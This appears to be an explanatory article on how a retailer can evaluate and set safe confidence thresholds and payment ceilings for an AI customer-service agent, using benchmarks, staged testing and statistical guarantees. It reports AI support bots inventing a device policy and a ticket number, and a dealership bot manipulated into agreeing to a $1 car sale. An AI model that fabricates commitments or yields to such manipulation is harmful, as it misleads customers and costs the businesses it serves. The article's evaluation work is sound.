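Air Canada's employees refused the refund, as a payment ceiling would have, but the airline still had to pay damages. The customer had already bought the ticket by the time a person reviewed the request. A control on promises, such as the fixed policy text suggested earlier, has to act before the customer reads a promise.

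### Invented facts and a wrong price

Cursor, a code editor with built-in AI, had a similar failure in April 2025. Some users were logged out when they switched computers. The company's email support agent told one of them that a new policy limited each subscription to one device. No such policy existed, but some customers announced they were cancelling. Michael Truell, a co-founder, apologized and attributed the reply to an AI support bot.

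The Air Canada chatbot's answer could have been checked against a correct page that contradicted it, but Cursor's agent described a policy that wasn't written down anywhere. A program could still have blocked the reply by requiring a source for every statement about policy. Comparing repeated runs might also have raised doubts, because a made-up explanation may change from one run to the next. A limit on refunds or account changes would have made no difference.

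In April 2026, Facebook's AI support gave out a ticket number it had invented. A ticket number implies that the company has recorded the problem and will follow it up, so a customer who believes this may stop asking for help. The simplest remedy is to have the ticketing system create the number and an ordinary program insert it in the reply, so that the program has no number to insert unless a ticket exists.

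In July 2026, the agent at Who Gives A Crap, which sells toilet paper, confirmed a wrong price. Looking up the price before replying would have prevented this if the agent simply agreed to a figure the customer suggested, but not if the shop's own price list was wrong.

A threshold is unlikely to catch errors in the source material, as the outdated returns policy showed. Checking the answer against the source won't catch them either, because the two agree. Suppose the retailer's product page lists the 38-dollar kettle at 28 dollars. The agent will confirm that price with good reason to be confident, and only a comparison with another record, such as recent sales, would reveal the mistake.

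### What each limit can catch

The five cases and the retailer's earlier examples suggest the following classification:

| Failure | Example at the retailer | Threshold | Safe zone and ceilings |
|---|---|---|---|
| The agent is unsure but acts anyway | It guesses which of two $12 items came back | Stops it | Limit the loss |
| The source is wrong | It refunds under an outdated returns policy | Misses it | Limit the loss |
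| A statement creates a commitment | It promises free returns for 60 days | Stops it only if the score tests the statement against the policy | Miss it |
| An impostor asks for access | It receives a request for a new account email | Misses it | Stop it |
| One mistake repeats across customers | It issues the same wrong refund 400 times | Misses it if the scores are high | Stop it once the total reaches $2,000 |

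Deliberate manipulation also weakens a threshold. The retailer's refund threshold of 0.933 accepts errors in up to one in 15 cases at that score, on the assumption that the errors are spread among ordinary customers. An attacker who discovers which false story gets a high score can reuse it. The Reuters report describes an attacker who tricked a Chevrolet dealership's bot into agreeing to sell a Tahoe SUV for $1. In the same report, Engin Kirda of Northeastern University says scams that used to target people now target agents as well. The retailer's ceilings still hold against such an attacker, because they apply whatever score the story gets.

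The fifth row applies only to payments, so it doesn't cover false statements, which can also reach many customers but add nothing to any running total. Suppose the retailer's agent tells 300 customers a day for a week that returns are free for 60 days, when the real limit is 30. If one in 20 of those 2,100 customers relies on the promise for a 40-dollar purchase, the retailer faces claims of 4,200 dollars. The payment service records nothing unusual until the claims arrive weeks later.

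The retailer can reduce this delay by logging every policy statement the agent makes, with the version of the policy it used. Comparing this log with the current policy each day would reveal the error and identify the customers who need a correction. This doesn't prevent the first false promise, but it can keep the agent from repeating it for a week.

### Why publicised cases give no error rate

News coverage over-represents failures that involve famous companies, strange replies that fit in a screenshot, or customers angry enough to complain in public. A customer who wrongly receives a 45-dollar refund has little reason to report it. Cases that a threshold sends to a person rarely make the news, so the empty bottom row of the first table is not evidence that thresholds are useless.

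The number of failures is also hard to interpret without the number of cases handled. Meta disclosed how many people the breach affected, but the breach notices do not include the number of recovery requests the tool handled. If it handled a million, 20,225 wrongful resets would be an error rate of about 2%, but if it handled ten million, the rate would be about 0.2%.

Even a complete record of past cases could have been misleading before the attack began. Users who entered the address already on their account would have received their links correctly, with or without a working check. The tool could therefore have had a nearly perfect success rate on honest requests while anyone who entered a different address could still exploit the flaw.

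## Gathering evidence when the error rates are unknown

Before launch, the retailer doesn't know how often the agent will err on each intent, what some of those errors will cost, or how closely the confidence score will match the agent's accuracy with the retailer's customers. Costs are the easiest to estimate, although the retailer can only guess how many wrongly refused customers will never come back. Error rates and the reliability of the confidence score depend on the retailer's model, instructions, tools, policy and customers, so no other company can supply them. DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju found that even a single model can be overconfident on one task and underconfident on another.

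### What benchmarks can tell a company

A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with known answers. The best-known one for customer service is τ-bench, in which a second language model plays the customer and follows private instructions, for example to return a water bottle and exchange a pet bed for the cheapest version. The agent sees only the conversation, the shop's policy and its tools' results. Yao and colleagues wrote the instructions so that the policy allows one correct outcome. A program can grade each run by comparing the shop's final records with that outcome and checking that the agent gave the customer the facts she asked for.

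The benchmark also measures how consistent an agent is. Its measure, pass^k, is the chance that an agent succeeds in all of k attempts at the same task. If the agent succeeds in c of n attempts, the estimate for that task is:

C(c, k) / C(n, k)

C(c, k) is the number of ways to choose k attempts from c. With six successes in eight attempts, 15 of the 28 possible pairs contain two successes, so pass^2 is 0.54. The benchmark averages these figures over all tasks.

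In 2024, GPT-4o succeeded in about 61% of attempts at the retail tasks, but its pass^8 was only about 25%. If all tasks had been equally hard and the attempts independent, pass^8 would have been 0.61 to the eighth power, or about 2%. So GPT-4o must have handled some tasks reliably and repeatedly failed others. This is better for a company than failures spread evenly across tasks, because the company can find the requests that the agent usually gets wrong and send them to people.

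Scores have since risen a great deal. In *J-tau*, Yano, Hirako and colleagues (2026) reran the English tasks with corrected scoring, and the stronger models completed 81% to 89% of the retail tasks. Models score lower on banking tasks. Sierra, the company behind τ-bench, built a simulated bank where the agent has to find the rules in 698 documents. At launch, the best model completed about 25% of the tasks, and about 40% when it was given exactly the documents it needed. Qwen3.8 Max now leads Artificial Analysis' *τ³-Banking Benchmark* with 51.3%.

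The benchmark contains errors. The Princeton page *τ-bench (airline, original)* lists known faults in 24 of the 50 original airline tasks, such as wrong answer keys. Yano and colleagues found that about 10% of the airline and retail tasks were still invalid after later revisions. They also found that the scoring program discarded runs in which the agent kept sending empty replies instead of counting them as failures. Correcting this cut one small model's airline score from 93.3% to 28.7%.

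The retailer cannot learn its own error rate from a benchmark score, even a perfect one, largely because the benchmark's customers are simulated. *Rufus-Air* (2026) reports that one agent's retail score rose from 57.0% to 80.7% when only the model playing the customer changed. Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks*, had 451 people play the customers in 165 tasks. The agent succeeded 63.6% of the time with people and up to 77.8% of the time with simulated customers. People wrote tersely, held back details until asked, and complained when the agent got something wrong, while the simulated customers were mostly polite and gave all the details at once.

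Success also depends on who the customers are. In *Lost in Simulation* (Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues, 2026), a GPT-4o agent succeeded in 50.6% of retail tasks with American speakers of Standard American English and 39.4% with speakers of African American Vernacular English. Among people aged 55 and over, the figures were 52.1% and 33.4%, though the second group had only 22 participants. GPT-4o is an old model and newer ones may have a smaller gap, but the retailer would need to check.

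Company policies are also more complete and consistent in a benchmark than in a real business. *τ^τ-Bench* (2026), which tests how well AI systems can build customer service agents, includes every policy fact in its materials and checks that the documents agree. Its limitations section notes that real companies have unwritten rules and rules that contradict each other.

Benchmarks are still useful for choosing which models to try, since rankings tend to be more stable than scores. In the *Rufus-Air* comparison, the four agents ranked in the same order on the telecom tasks with all three simulated customers. If strong models fail more than one retail benchmark task in ten, the retailer needs good evidence before it believes that its own agent fails only one in fifty. But some benchmark failures are tasks left undone rather than wrong actions, so a 15% failure rate doesn't mean that 15% of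 refunds would be wrong.

### From old tickets to live cases

The retailer can collect its own evidence in four stages that give the agent increasing influence over real customers.

A company can start by replaying old tickets. A program gives the agent a closed case, with the order records and policy as they stood when the customer wrote, and compares the agent's proposal with the right outcome. The records must be restored because current ones would reveal how the case was resolved, for example by showing that a refund had already been issued. Replay costs little, harms nobody and can cover thousands of cases in a day.

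Replaying archived conversations can't show how customers would react to the agent's own words. Suppose a member of staff originally asked for a photo of the cracked kettle, but the agent asks when the parcel arrived. The customer's next message in the archive is a photo, which doesn't answer the agent's question. The replay no longer makes sense from that point, so the retailer should test one decision at a time, giving the agent the real conversation up to that decision. A simulated customer could answer the agent's question, but would probably be more cooperative than a real one.

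In shadow mode, the agent works on today's cases while staff decide them without seeing its proposals. This tests the agent on the current policy, products and mix of customers, and shows whether the live systems supply the data it needs. But customers are still answering a human, so shadow mode can't show how they would respond to the agent. It also can't reveal mistakes such as paying twice after a retry, because the agent's proposals aren't carried out.

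Disagreement with staff is a poor measure of the agent's error rate. If the agent errs in 5% of cases and staff independently err in 3%, they will disagree in about 8% of cases, and the agent will be right in more than a third of those. If both follow the same outdated policy, they will agree and both be wrong. Someone has to settle the disagreements and check a sample of the cases where the two agree.

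In the next stage, drafts for approval, the agent writes the reply or prepares the refund and a person releases it. LegalZoom's *Earning the Right to Act* describes this kind of setup for correcting customer records. The agent can propose a change but has no tool for making it. Its proposal appears in a staff chat with buttons to approve or reject it, and only members of an authorized group can approve. The system then rereads the record and rejects the proposal if the data has changed in the meantime.

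Drafts show how customers respond to the agent's wording, at least when staff send it unedited. They are weaker evidence of whether the agent was right, because reviewers may approve them too readily. For a random tenth of drafts, the retailer could have a second person decide the case without seeing the draft.

Finally, the agent can complete a small share of cases alone, with a person reviewing every one soon afterwards. A program should choose these cases at random from the safe zone, because staff would probably pick easy ones. With about 50 small refunds a day, a 10% share gives five cases a day. If the agent were wrong 7% of the time, 44 such refunds would include about three errors and cost the retailer about 180 dollars.

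This is the only stage that tests the whole process, including what customers do after they receive the money. But it can't show how the agent handles events missing from a small sample, or fraudsters who haven't yet discovered that an agent issues refunds.

### Labelling a case right or wrong

All of these stages depend on someone deciding whether the agent was right, and different methods can give very different answers. After each conversation in their study, Zhou and colleagues asked the person playing the customer whether the task had succeeded. People rated the task successful in 70.6% of the runs that τ-bench's program had marked as failures, and unsuccessful or only partly successful in 33% of the runs it had marked as passes. The retailer can't rely on either the customer's judgment or the program's alone, because a customer may be delighted to receive money she isn't owed, and the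 database can be correct even when the agent has broken a rule. Yao and colleagues acknowledge that an agent can pass after making a return without the confirmation that the policy requires.

For a refund, the retailer should label several things separately:

- whether the agent chose the right customer, order and amount
- whether it made the required checks before paying
- whether everything it told the customer was true

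The labeller should work out the correct result from the records before looking at what the agent did. Two people should label some of the same cases, because frequent disagreement suggests that the policy is unclear. Some cases can't be labelled right away. For example, the retailer may learn that an address is wrong only when a parcel fails to arrive, so it shouldn't count address changes as correct on the day the agent makes them.

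Labelling is slow, and many companies would like a language model to do it. *trajectory-judge* (Mohammadi, 2026) tested such "judges" on a simulated refund desk. A script handled 100 cases correctly, and a program then created 300 faulty versions by inserting one fault into each. In some, the agent issued a refund without checking eligibility. When the customer was owed a full-price refund, the amount and the reply were identical to those in the correct case.

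One judge model received only the customer's request and the final reply. On the four types of fault that left the reply unchanged, it flagged between 34% and 76% of the faulty cases, but it flagged the correct versions equally often, so it wasn't detecting those faults. When the same model received every step and instructions to check each one, it flagged all 200 of these faults and none of the 100 correct cases.

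The step-by-step judge was poor at checking the reply itself. To some replies, Mohammadi added one of four invented promises, such as a claim to have cancelled a subscription that appeared in no record. The judge caught one of the promises all eight times, but the other three only once in 42 cases. It also did worse on faults that arose naturally. When a model ran the refund desk in 60 cases, fixed rules found 13 failures, all cases the agent had abandoned too early. A later run of the judge flagged only six.

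The retailer could use an ordinary program to confirm that the agent checked eligibility before each refund, and have people compare the agent's statements with the records. A skipped check should count as a fault even if the customer was entitled to the money, because if the agent skips the check again, it will pay the next customer who isn't entitled to a refund. When the customer was entitled, the fault costs nothing, so the retailer should leave it out of the error rate that it compares with the cost of a review, and track it as a warning.

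### How many error-free cases are enough

Suppose the agent's true error rate is e. The chance that n independent cases all turn out right is (1 − e)^n. If that chance is 5% or less and the retailer still sees no errors, it can conclude with 95% confidence that the true rate is below e. Taking logarithms of (1 − e)^n ≤ 0.05 gives:

n ≥ ln(0.05) / ln(1 − e)

The sign flips because ln(1 − e) is negative. For small error rates, n is roughly 3/e.

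The relevant e for each intent is the break-even error rate, the cost of a review divided by the cost of an error:

| Intent | Break-even error rate | Error-free cases needed |
|---|---|---|
| Order status | 50% | 5 |
| Address change | 10% | 29 |
| Refund | 6.7% | 44 |
| Change of account email | 0.2% | 1,497 |

The retailer can use these figures to test whether automating a whole intent would cost less than reviewing all of it, but not to justify letting through a particular borderline case. Because the test uses the intent's average error rate, an intent can pass even if its lowest-scoring cases are wrong half the time. An intent with safe high-scoring cases can also fail. In the earlier coverage example, refunds had an error rate of 7% overall but 2.1% among cases scored 0.95 or more. The retailer can run the same test on the high-scoring group alone if it defines the group in advance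 and draws all 44 cases from it. Comparing several thresholds on the same cases takes more evidence.

Even an agent well under the limit can easily fail this test. One that gets 2% of refunds wrong has only a 41% chance of completing 44 cases without an error. Allowing one error in 70 cases makes the test easier to pass and gives the same 95% confidence, but the retailer has to choose between the two plans before testing starts. If it plans for 44 cases and extends the test to 70 after seeing one error, an agent right at the 6.7% limit will pass about 7% of the time instead of at most 5%.

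The cases also have to be independent and typical. Forty-four refunds from the afternoon after a sale may all be for the same discounted toaster, in which case the retailer learns little from them about refunds for kettles. Spreading the sample over several weeks and products takes longer but makes the result more believable.

At 30 requests a week, the retailer would need about 50 weeks to collect 1,497 changes of account email, and all of them would have to be free of errors. The model or its instructions would probably change during that time, which would make the early cases doubtful evidence. The retailer would also save at most 120 dollars a week, the cost of reviewing these requests. These are strong reasons to leave account email changes outside the safe zone.

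Replaying the roughly 1,560 such requests in a year's archive would be quick, but it wouldn't solve the problem, because the archive records what staff decided, not who was really writing. An impostor whom staff believed looks like a genuine customer unless the owner complained. Replay also can't show how an impostor would adapt to the agent's questions.

### Borrowing evidence from other intents

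The retailer will have plenty of labelled order status cases and very few account emails. A beta-binomial model lets the common intents inform estimates for the rare ones. It assumes that each intent has its own true error rate and that these rates come from a shared beta distribution, a curve between 0 and 1 whose shape depends on two numbers, a and b. If an intent has x errors in n cases, its estimated error rate is:

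(a + x) / (a + b + n)

The shared average is a / (a + b), and a + b sets how much weight that average has in each intent's estimate. With a = 2 and b = 38, the average is 5% and has the same weight as 40 extra cases.

| Intent | Labelled cases | Errors | Rate on its own | Pooled estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Order status | 600 | 30 | 5.0% | 5.0% |
| Address change | 100 | 2 | 2.0% | 2.9% |
| Refund | 40 | 3 | 7.5% | 6.25% |
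| Change of account email | 10 | 0 | 0% | 4.0% |

Pooling corrects the implausible estimate of a zero error rate for account emails and narrows the uncertainty. Ten error-free cases alone are compatible with an error rate of up to 26%. With pooling, the upper limit falls to about 9%.

That extra precision depends on an assumption that is bad for account emails. Mistakes about order status come from misread tracking data, whereas the expensive mistakes with account emails come from impostors. Six hundred questions about parcels can't be used to estimate how many impostors will write in or how many the agent will believe. If the true error rate were 10%, each unreviewed email change would cost 200 dollars on average, not the 80 dollars that the pooled estimate implies.

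The refund intent's own error rate of 7.5% is above the break-even rate of 6.7%, but its pooled estimate is below it, so pooling alone would change the decision. If the pooling were a quarter as strong (a = 0.5 and b = 9.5), the estimate would be 7.0% and the decision would change back. Four intents are far too few to establish how strong the pooling should be. When the decision depends on that strength, the retailer should label more refunds.

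Pooling works better for cases that can go wrong in the same way. The retailer could pool refunds for damaged, late and unwanted goods, which use the same tools and mostly the same policy. It could also pool errors that have the same cause across different intents, since opening the wrong order is much the same mistake in an address change as in a refund.

### Errors too rare to appear in a sample

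Suppose that in one refund out of 10,000, the agent enters the amount in cents where the payment system expects dollars, so a 200-dollar refund becomes 20,000 dollars. The losses average about 2 dollars per refund, half the price of a review. But a sample of 1,000 refunds has a 90% chance of containing no such error, and the retailer would then estimate the cost at zero. If the sample contained one, the estimate would be about 20 dollars per refund, ten times too high. Showing that the error rate is below one in 10,000 would take about 30,000 refunds without such an error, or 600 days at 50 refunds a day.

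An average can hide this kind of error even when it does occur. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) combines measurements of agents' consistency, robustness and predictability into one score. It leaves safety out because an agent that behaves safely 99% of the time and causes a catastrophe in the other 1% could still have a good average. The paper also cites the American aviation regulator's target of one catastrophic error per billion flight hours. By the formula above, demonstrating that rate through observation alone would take about three billion hours without such an error.

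Deliberate attacks are even harder to sample, because their rate can be zero throughout a month of testing and then jump once somebody posts a working trick.

The retailer therefore has to set its ceilings before it collects any samples, and base them on the worst that an action could do. The 50-dollar ceiling in the payment service sends the 20,000-dollar refund to a person even if nobody foresaw the mix-up between cents and dollars. The ceiling also makes a small sample much more informative. After 44 error-free refunds, the error rate could still be as high as 6.6%. At that rate, the expected loss is at most about 4 dollars per refund if no error can cost more than 60 dollars, but it could be as high as about 1,300 dollars if an error can cost 20,000 dollars.

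## Choosing a first threshold from a small labelled sample

If the retailer tries several thresholds on its labelled cases and adopts the loosest one whose error rate looks acceptable, that threshold tends to be too loose, because the retailer used the same cases to choose it and to measure its error rate.

Suppose the retailer wants at most 2% of the cases the agent completes to be wrong, and one threshold has a true error rate of 3%. A sample of 200 completed cases has a 28% chance of containing four errors or fewer, which would make this threshold look acceptable. Trying more such thresholds makes it more likely that at least one will look acceptable by luck. With five, each tested on a separate sample of 200, the chance would be 81%. In practice the thresholds share most of their cases, so the chance is lower than 81% but still higher than with one threshold.

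Jung, Brahman and Choi (2024), in *Trust or Escalate*, measured how often a threshold chosen on a small labelled sample fails on new cases. They had language models judge which of two summaries people would prefer, and wanted the accepted judgments to match people's preferences at least 90% of the time. In each of 1,000 random splits of the data, they chose a threshold on 500 labelled cases and checked it on others. The loosest threshold that reached 90% on the labelled cases also reached it on the new ones in only 47.5% to 79% of splits, depending on the model. Thresholds chosen with a statistical test reached it in 90.8% of splits, close to the 90% they had designed for. The system with the tested thresholds also used three models in sequence, so the comparison isn't exact. It accepted 55.7% of cases, nearly as many as the 57.7% GPT-4 accepted with an untested threshold.

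*Calibration and Risk-Budgeted Decisions with System One Models* (Messoudi and Mansar, 2026) reports a similar comparison, mostly on models that return a score for a yes-or-no decision instead of writing text. Thresholds picked on observed error exceeded their target on new data in 51.7% of settings, while thresholds chosen by the testing method did so in 7.8%. The 51.7% figure overstates the problem, because a threshold whose true error rate exactly matched the target would also exceed it on new data about half the time, and the average excess was only 1.2 percentage points. The testing method also avoided some failures by returning no threshold in 129 of 282 settings.

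### Three methods on one sample

To compare the remedies, suppose the retailer replays 1,000 address changes from its archive and labels each one. It wants an error rate of at most 2%, because its 40-dollar estimate for a misdelivered parcel leaves out the parcel's importance to the customer. It also accepts a 5% chance of a false pass, where an unrepresentative sample leads it to approve a threshold whose true error rate is above 2%.

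| Threshold | Cases completed | Errors | Observed error rate | p |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 400 | 1 | 0.25% | 0.003 |
| 0.90 | 600 | 5 | 0.83% | 0.019 |
| 0.85 | 750 | 10 | 1.33% | 0.116 |

The last column is the chance of seeing so few errors if the true rate were exactly 2%. For K errors in N completed cases, it is:

p = Σ C(N, k) × 0.02^k × 0.98^(N − k), summed from k = 0 to K

A small p is evidence that the true rate is below 2%. The calculation uses the scores only to decide which cases the agent completes, so the scores don't have to be calibrated. If they rank cases badly, the agent will complete fewer cases, but the test is still valid.

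*Selective Classification for Deep Neural Networks* (Geifman and El-Yaniv, 2017) describes a method called selection with guaranteed risk. A program sorts the labelled cases by score and tests the threshold in the middle. If that threshold passes, the program tries a lower one, and if it fails, a higher one, halving the remaining range each time. With 1,000 cases this takes 10 tests. To limit the total chance of a false pass to 5%, each test must use a tenth of that, so a threshold passes only if p is 0.005 or less. Of the three thresholds in the table, only 0.95 passes.

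The program reports its final threshold and an upper bound on the error rate. The retailer still has to compare that bound with its target, because the bound can be far above the target if the scores rank cases badly. Geifman and El-Yaniv tested the method on image recognition. On one standard set of photographs, with about 5,000 labelled images and a 0.1% chance of a false pass, they could guarantee an error rate of at most 1% while the classifier handled 78% of the images. They suggested future uses including "robotic sales representatives", which could do great harm by answering questions they don't fully understand.

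*Learn then Test* (Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues, 2021) shows how to avoid dividing the 5%. Before looking at the labelled sample, the retailer lists its thresholds from strictest to loosest. It then tests them in that order, each at the full 5%, and stops at the first failure. If some thresholds on the list have true error rates above 2%, the retailer can approve one of them only if the first of them passes its test, and the chance of that is at most 5%.

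In the example, the thresholds 0.95 and 0.90 pass and 0.85 fails, so the retailer chooses 0.90. The observed error rate at 0.85 is 1.3%, but 10 errors in 750 cases are compatible with a true rate of up to 2.25%. The 0.85 threshold would have passed with eight errors.

*Learn then Test* also covers the simpler Bonferroni correction, which divides the 5% equally among all the thresholds. With three thresholds, each would need a p-value of 0.0167 or less to pass, and 0.90 would narrowly fail. *Risk-Controlled Lean-as-Judge for Natural-Language Mathematical Reasoning* (2026) instead describes choosing a threshold on one part of the sample and testing only that threshold on the rest. This needs no correction, but it leaves fewer cases for the test. Half of the retailer's sample would contain about 300 completed cases at 0.90, and two errors among them would be enough for 0.90 to fail.

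Testing from strict to loose can stop too early if the first threshold is too strict. If the retailer's list began at 0.99 and only 100 cases scored that high, p would be 0.13 even with no errors, and the test would stop before it reached 0.95. The first threshold has to let through at least 149 cases, by the earlier formula for error-free cases. The retailer can estimate how many cases each threshold lets through by scoring other requests, which don't need labels.

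The third method, from Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2022), in *Conformal Risk Control*, limits an average. For errors that either happen or don't, the rule is to choose the loosest threshold that satisfies:

(errors + 1) / (n + 1) ≤ target

n counts all labelled cases, including those the agent would escalate, and the 1 is added in case the next case is an error. With 1,000 cases and a 2% target, the rule allows up to 19 errors. All three thresholds pass easily, so the retailer could try looser ones.

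The rule is so lenient partly because it limits the cases the agent gets wrong as a share of all requests, rather than of the requests it completes. If the agent completed 800 of 1,000 requests and got 19 wrong, it would satisfy the 2% limit with an automated error rate of 2.4%. The rule uses the share of all requests because it requires a measure of error that can't rise as the threshold gets stricter. The automated error rate can rise, because a stricter threshold might exclude ten correct cases and no wrong ones.

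Two more recent methods address this restriction. *Conformal Risk Control for Non-Monotonic Losses* (2026) extends the approach to measures that can rise as well as fall. *Stability-Compensated Threshold Calibration for Selection-Conditioned Risk Control in Large Language Models* (2026) applies its guarantee, which holds on average, directly to the error rate among accepted answers.

| Method | What it limits | How the limit holds | Loosest of the three thresholds allowed |
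|---|---|---|---|
| Selection with guaranteed risk | Errors among completed cases | In at least 95% of samples | 0.95 |
| Learn then Test | Errors among completed cases | In at least 95% of samples | 0.90 |
| Conformal risk control | Completed errors among all requests | On average over samples | 0.85 |

### High probability and on average

A guarantee on average covers all the samples the retailer might have drawn, but the retailer will set its threshold from only one. *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* (2024), a textbook, states that the average is taken over both the labelled data and the new case. If half of all possible samples led to an error rate of 1% and the other half to 3%, the average would be 2%, and a guarantee of 2% on average would hold. But a retailer with a sample from the second half would have a 3% error rate.

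Angelopoulos and colleagues used conformal risk control to set thresholds for a program that outlines growths in medical images, aiming to miss at most 10% of the affected area. Over 1,000 random splits of the data, the program missed 9.87% on average, with a standard deviation of 1.14 percentage points. If the results were roughly symmetrical, about 45% of the splits exceeded 10%, though some of the variation between splits comes from the images used to check the thresholds.

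A high-probability guarantee limits the retailer's chance of getting a bad threshold, which makes it the better choice for a single shop. It doesn't limit how bad that threshold can be, so the retailer still needs its ceilings. A guarantee that holds only on average may be enough for a vendor that sets thresholds for hundreds of shops and cares about total errors, although individual shops could still get bad thresholds.

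Researchers have applied both kinds of guarantee to language models. *Selective Risk Certification for LLM Outputs via Information-Lift Statistics* (2025) gives a high-probability bound on errors among accepted outputs. *Decoupling Solving from Abstention* (2026) applies the average rule to models that solve reasoning problems. With 300 labelled problems and a target of 6.5%, a threshold satisfies the rule if it lets through at most 18 wrong answers.

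*ToolChain-CRC* (2026) is the closest to customer service. It applies conformal risk control to complete runs of a tool-using agent, with labels for each search, tool call and final answer. When the run's risk score crosses the limit, the agent can search again, use a safer tool or escalate. Such methods haven't yet replaced manual tuning. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that operators of their gate set its threshold by hand and may need some trial and error in each new setting.

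### A separate guarantee for each intent

A threshold can meet its overall error target while one intent has a high error rate. Suppose the agent completes 900 order status questions with a 1% error rate and 100 refunds with an 11% error rate. It makes nine order status errors and 11 refund errors, so the overall rate is 2%. The order status errors cost the retailer $72, but the refund errors cost $660, which is more than the $400 it would have cost to send all 100 refunds to a person.

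*Beyond Aggregate Risk* (Rahman, Rahman and colleagues, 2026) proves that under a pooled guarantee, the error rate within one group can be as high as the pooled limit divided by that group's share of the cases. Refunds make up a tenth of the cases here, so with a 2% limit their error rate could reach 20% without breaking the guarantee.

The pooled error rate also depends on the mix of requests. If refunds doubled to 20% of completed cases after a holiday, the overall error rate would rise to 3% even though the agent was no worse at either task. Salem, Pontes and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Hierarchical Group-Conditional Conformal Risk Control for Selective Prediction in Language Models*, using three small models that answered multiple-choice questions. When they changed the mix of question groups, the error rate under a single pooled threshold exceeded the 10% limit in up to 47% of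 trials.

Raising a shared threshold may not help the group for which the model is less accurate. *Selective Classification Can Magnify Disparities Across Groups* (2020) found that letting a model decline uncertain cases usually raises its average accuracy but can widen the accuracy gap between groups. This is easy to miss unless someone checks each group's accuracy separately.

The solution is to test each intent on its own cases, which takes more labels. The table shows the minimum number of labels for a 2% target, assuming no errors.

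| Guarantee | Cases per intent | Cases for four intents |
|---|---|---|
| On average | 49 | 196 |
| 95% for each intent separately | 149 | 596 |
| 95% for all four intents together | 217 | 868 |

The first row counts all labelled cases, and the other two count only those the agent would complete. With four separate tests, the chance of at least one false pass can approach 20%. To keep that chance at 5%, the retailer has to run each test at 1.25%, which is why the last row needs more cases.

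Salem and colleagues also divided the allowed chance of failure among their groups and required at least 30 labelled examples in each. On the easier of their two question sets, two of the three models then stayed within the limit in all 500 trials, but they answered 22 to 37 percentage points fewer questions than with the pooled threshold.

When a question failed the threshold for its own group, their system tried the threshold for a broader group. The retailer shouldn't copy this for refunds, because easy cases in a broader group can again obscure errors. Rahman and colleagues similarly pool groups that are too small to test alone. Like the earlier pooled estimates, this pooling suits only cases that can go wrong in the same way.

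The retailer could accept an error rate well above 2% for order status, where mistakes do little harm. Account email changes are outside the safe zone, so it needs large samples only for address changes and refunds.

### What the guarantees assume

All of these guarantees depend on future cases resembling the sample. Address changes from a quiet spring may not represent those in December, when more parcels are already in transit. Cases can also change after launch, so the threshold needs continued checking.

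The cases also have to be independent, as in the error-free test, so the retailer should count only one address change per customer.

A few wrong labels can also reverse the result. At the 0.90 threshold, the retailer found five errors in 600 cases. If the labellers had missed two more, the true count of seven would give a p-value of 0.087, and the threshold would fail. It's worth having a second person check the cases that the first labeller marked as correct.

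If every threshold fails, the retailer may rewrite the agent's instructions and test again on the same 1,000 cases. Repeating this until something passes means once more choosing and judging on the same data. Using a new sample each time helps, but an agent right at the 2% limit still has about a 40% chance of passing at least one of ten tests. To control this risk, the retailer can set the number of attempts in advance and divide the 5% chance of wrongly passing among them.

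### When no threshold passes

If no threshold passes, the safe response is to keep the intent in draft mode, where a person approves every action. This is common with strict targets. At a 5% target, Messoudi and Mansar found a passing threshold for only 10 of 47 combinations of model and dataset. As in the error-free test, a failure may only mean that the sample is too small.

If the observed error rate is already well below the target, the retailer can label more cases. At 0.85, the agent got 1.3% of address changes wrong. In a new sample with the same error rate, 17 errors in 1,275 completed cases would pass, with a p-value of 0.048. The agent completes about three-quarters of requests at that threshold, so the retailer would need to label about 1,700 requests.

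A better score can help more than extra labels. Messoudi and Mansar trained one small model further on about 10,000 labelled examples, which took 37 minutes on a single graphics card. Some threshold then passed in 31 of 36 settings, up from 13. However, the training examples have to be separate from the test sample, and a retailer that is just starting may not have enough.

The retailer can also narrow what the agent may do. If most errors involve customers who want one order sent to several addresses, the retailer could route those requests to staff and let the agent handle single-address changes. It should test the narrower version on new cases, because it chose the restriction based on errors in the old sample.

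### Choosing by guarantee or by cost

The cost-based rule would lead to a different threshold in the example. Moving the threshold from 0.90 to 0.85 would let the agent complete another 150 address changes, with five errors. At 40 dollars each, those errors would cost 200 dollars, while having people review the 150 cases would cost 600 dollars. There is strong evidence that these cases are worth automating. If their true error rate were 10%, the break-even rate for address changes, there would be only a 0.2% chance of five or fewer errors.

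Stopping at 0.90 therefore costs the retailer about 400 dollars more per 1,000 requests. That makes sense only if a misdelivered parcel costs at least 120 dollars, including the harm to the customer. A 2% target implies a price for errors, so the retailer should check whether it finds that price reasonable.

Geifman and El-Yaniv prefer a guarantee because meaningful costs are often hard to state. Their example is deciding when an autopilot should hand control back to a driver. A guarantee also suits a company that has promised a maximum error rate in a contract. The cost-based rule suits frequent, cheap errors whose cost the company can estimate with some confidence. For order status, a 2% limit would send many questions to people at 4 dollars each to prevent errors that cost 8 dollars each.

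Choosing a threshold by cost also requires guarding against selection bias. Bachar and colleagues chose the threshold with the lowest cost on one part of the data, then kept it fixed and measured its cost on separate test data. This gives a fair estimate of how the threshold performs but doesn't guarantee a limit on its error rate.

The retailer can also combine the two methods. Learn then Test allows the retailer to choose any threshold that passes, even after comparing costs on the same sample. For address changes, both 0.95 and 0.90 meet the 2% limit. The 200 cases between these thresholds contain four errors, which cost $160, while reviewing the cases would cost $800, so 0.90 is cheaper.

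## Widening and narrowing the limits after launch

Once the agent works alone, the retailer no longer learns the right answer in most cases. When a case goes to a person, that person's decision shows whether the agent's proposal was right. But when the agent completes a case itself, the retailer finds out about an error only if the customer complains, writes again about the same order or asks her bank to reverse a payment (a chargeback), which can take weeks. The retailer may never find out about some errors, such as refunds that customers weren't owed.

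Theorists call this one-sided feedback apple tasting. *Apple Tasting Revisited* (2021) explains the name with the example of a packing plant where someone judges apples by their looks and can find out whether one is rotten only by tasting it. At the retailer, escalating a case is like tasting an apple. If the agent is wrongly confident about some kind of refund, it never escalates one, so nobody corrects it.

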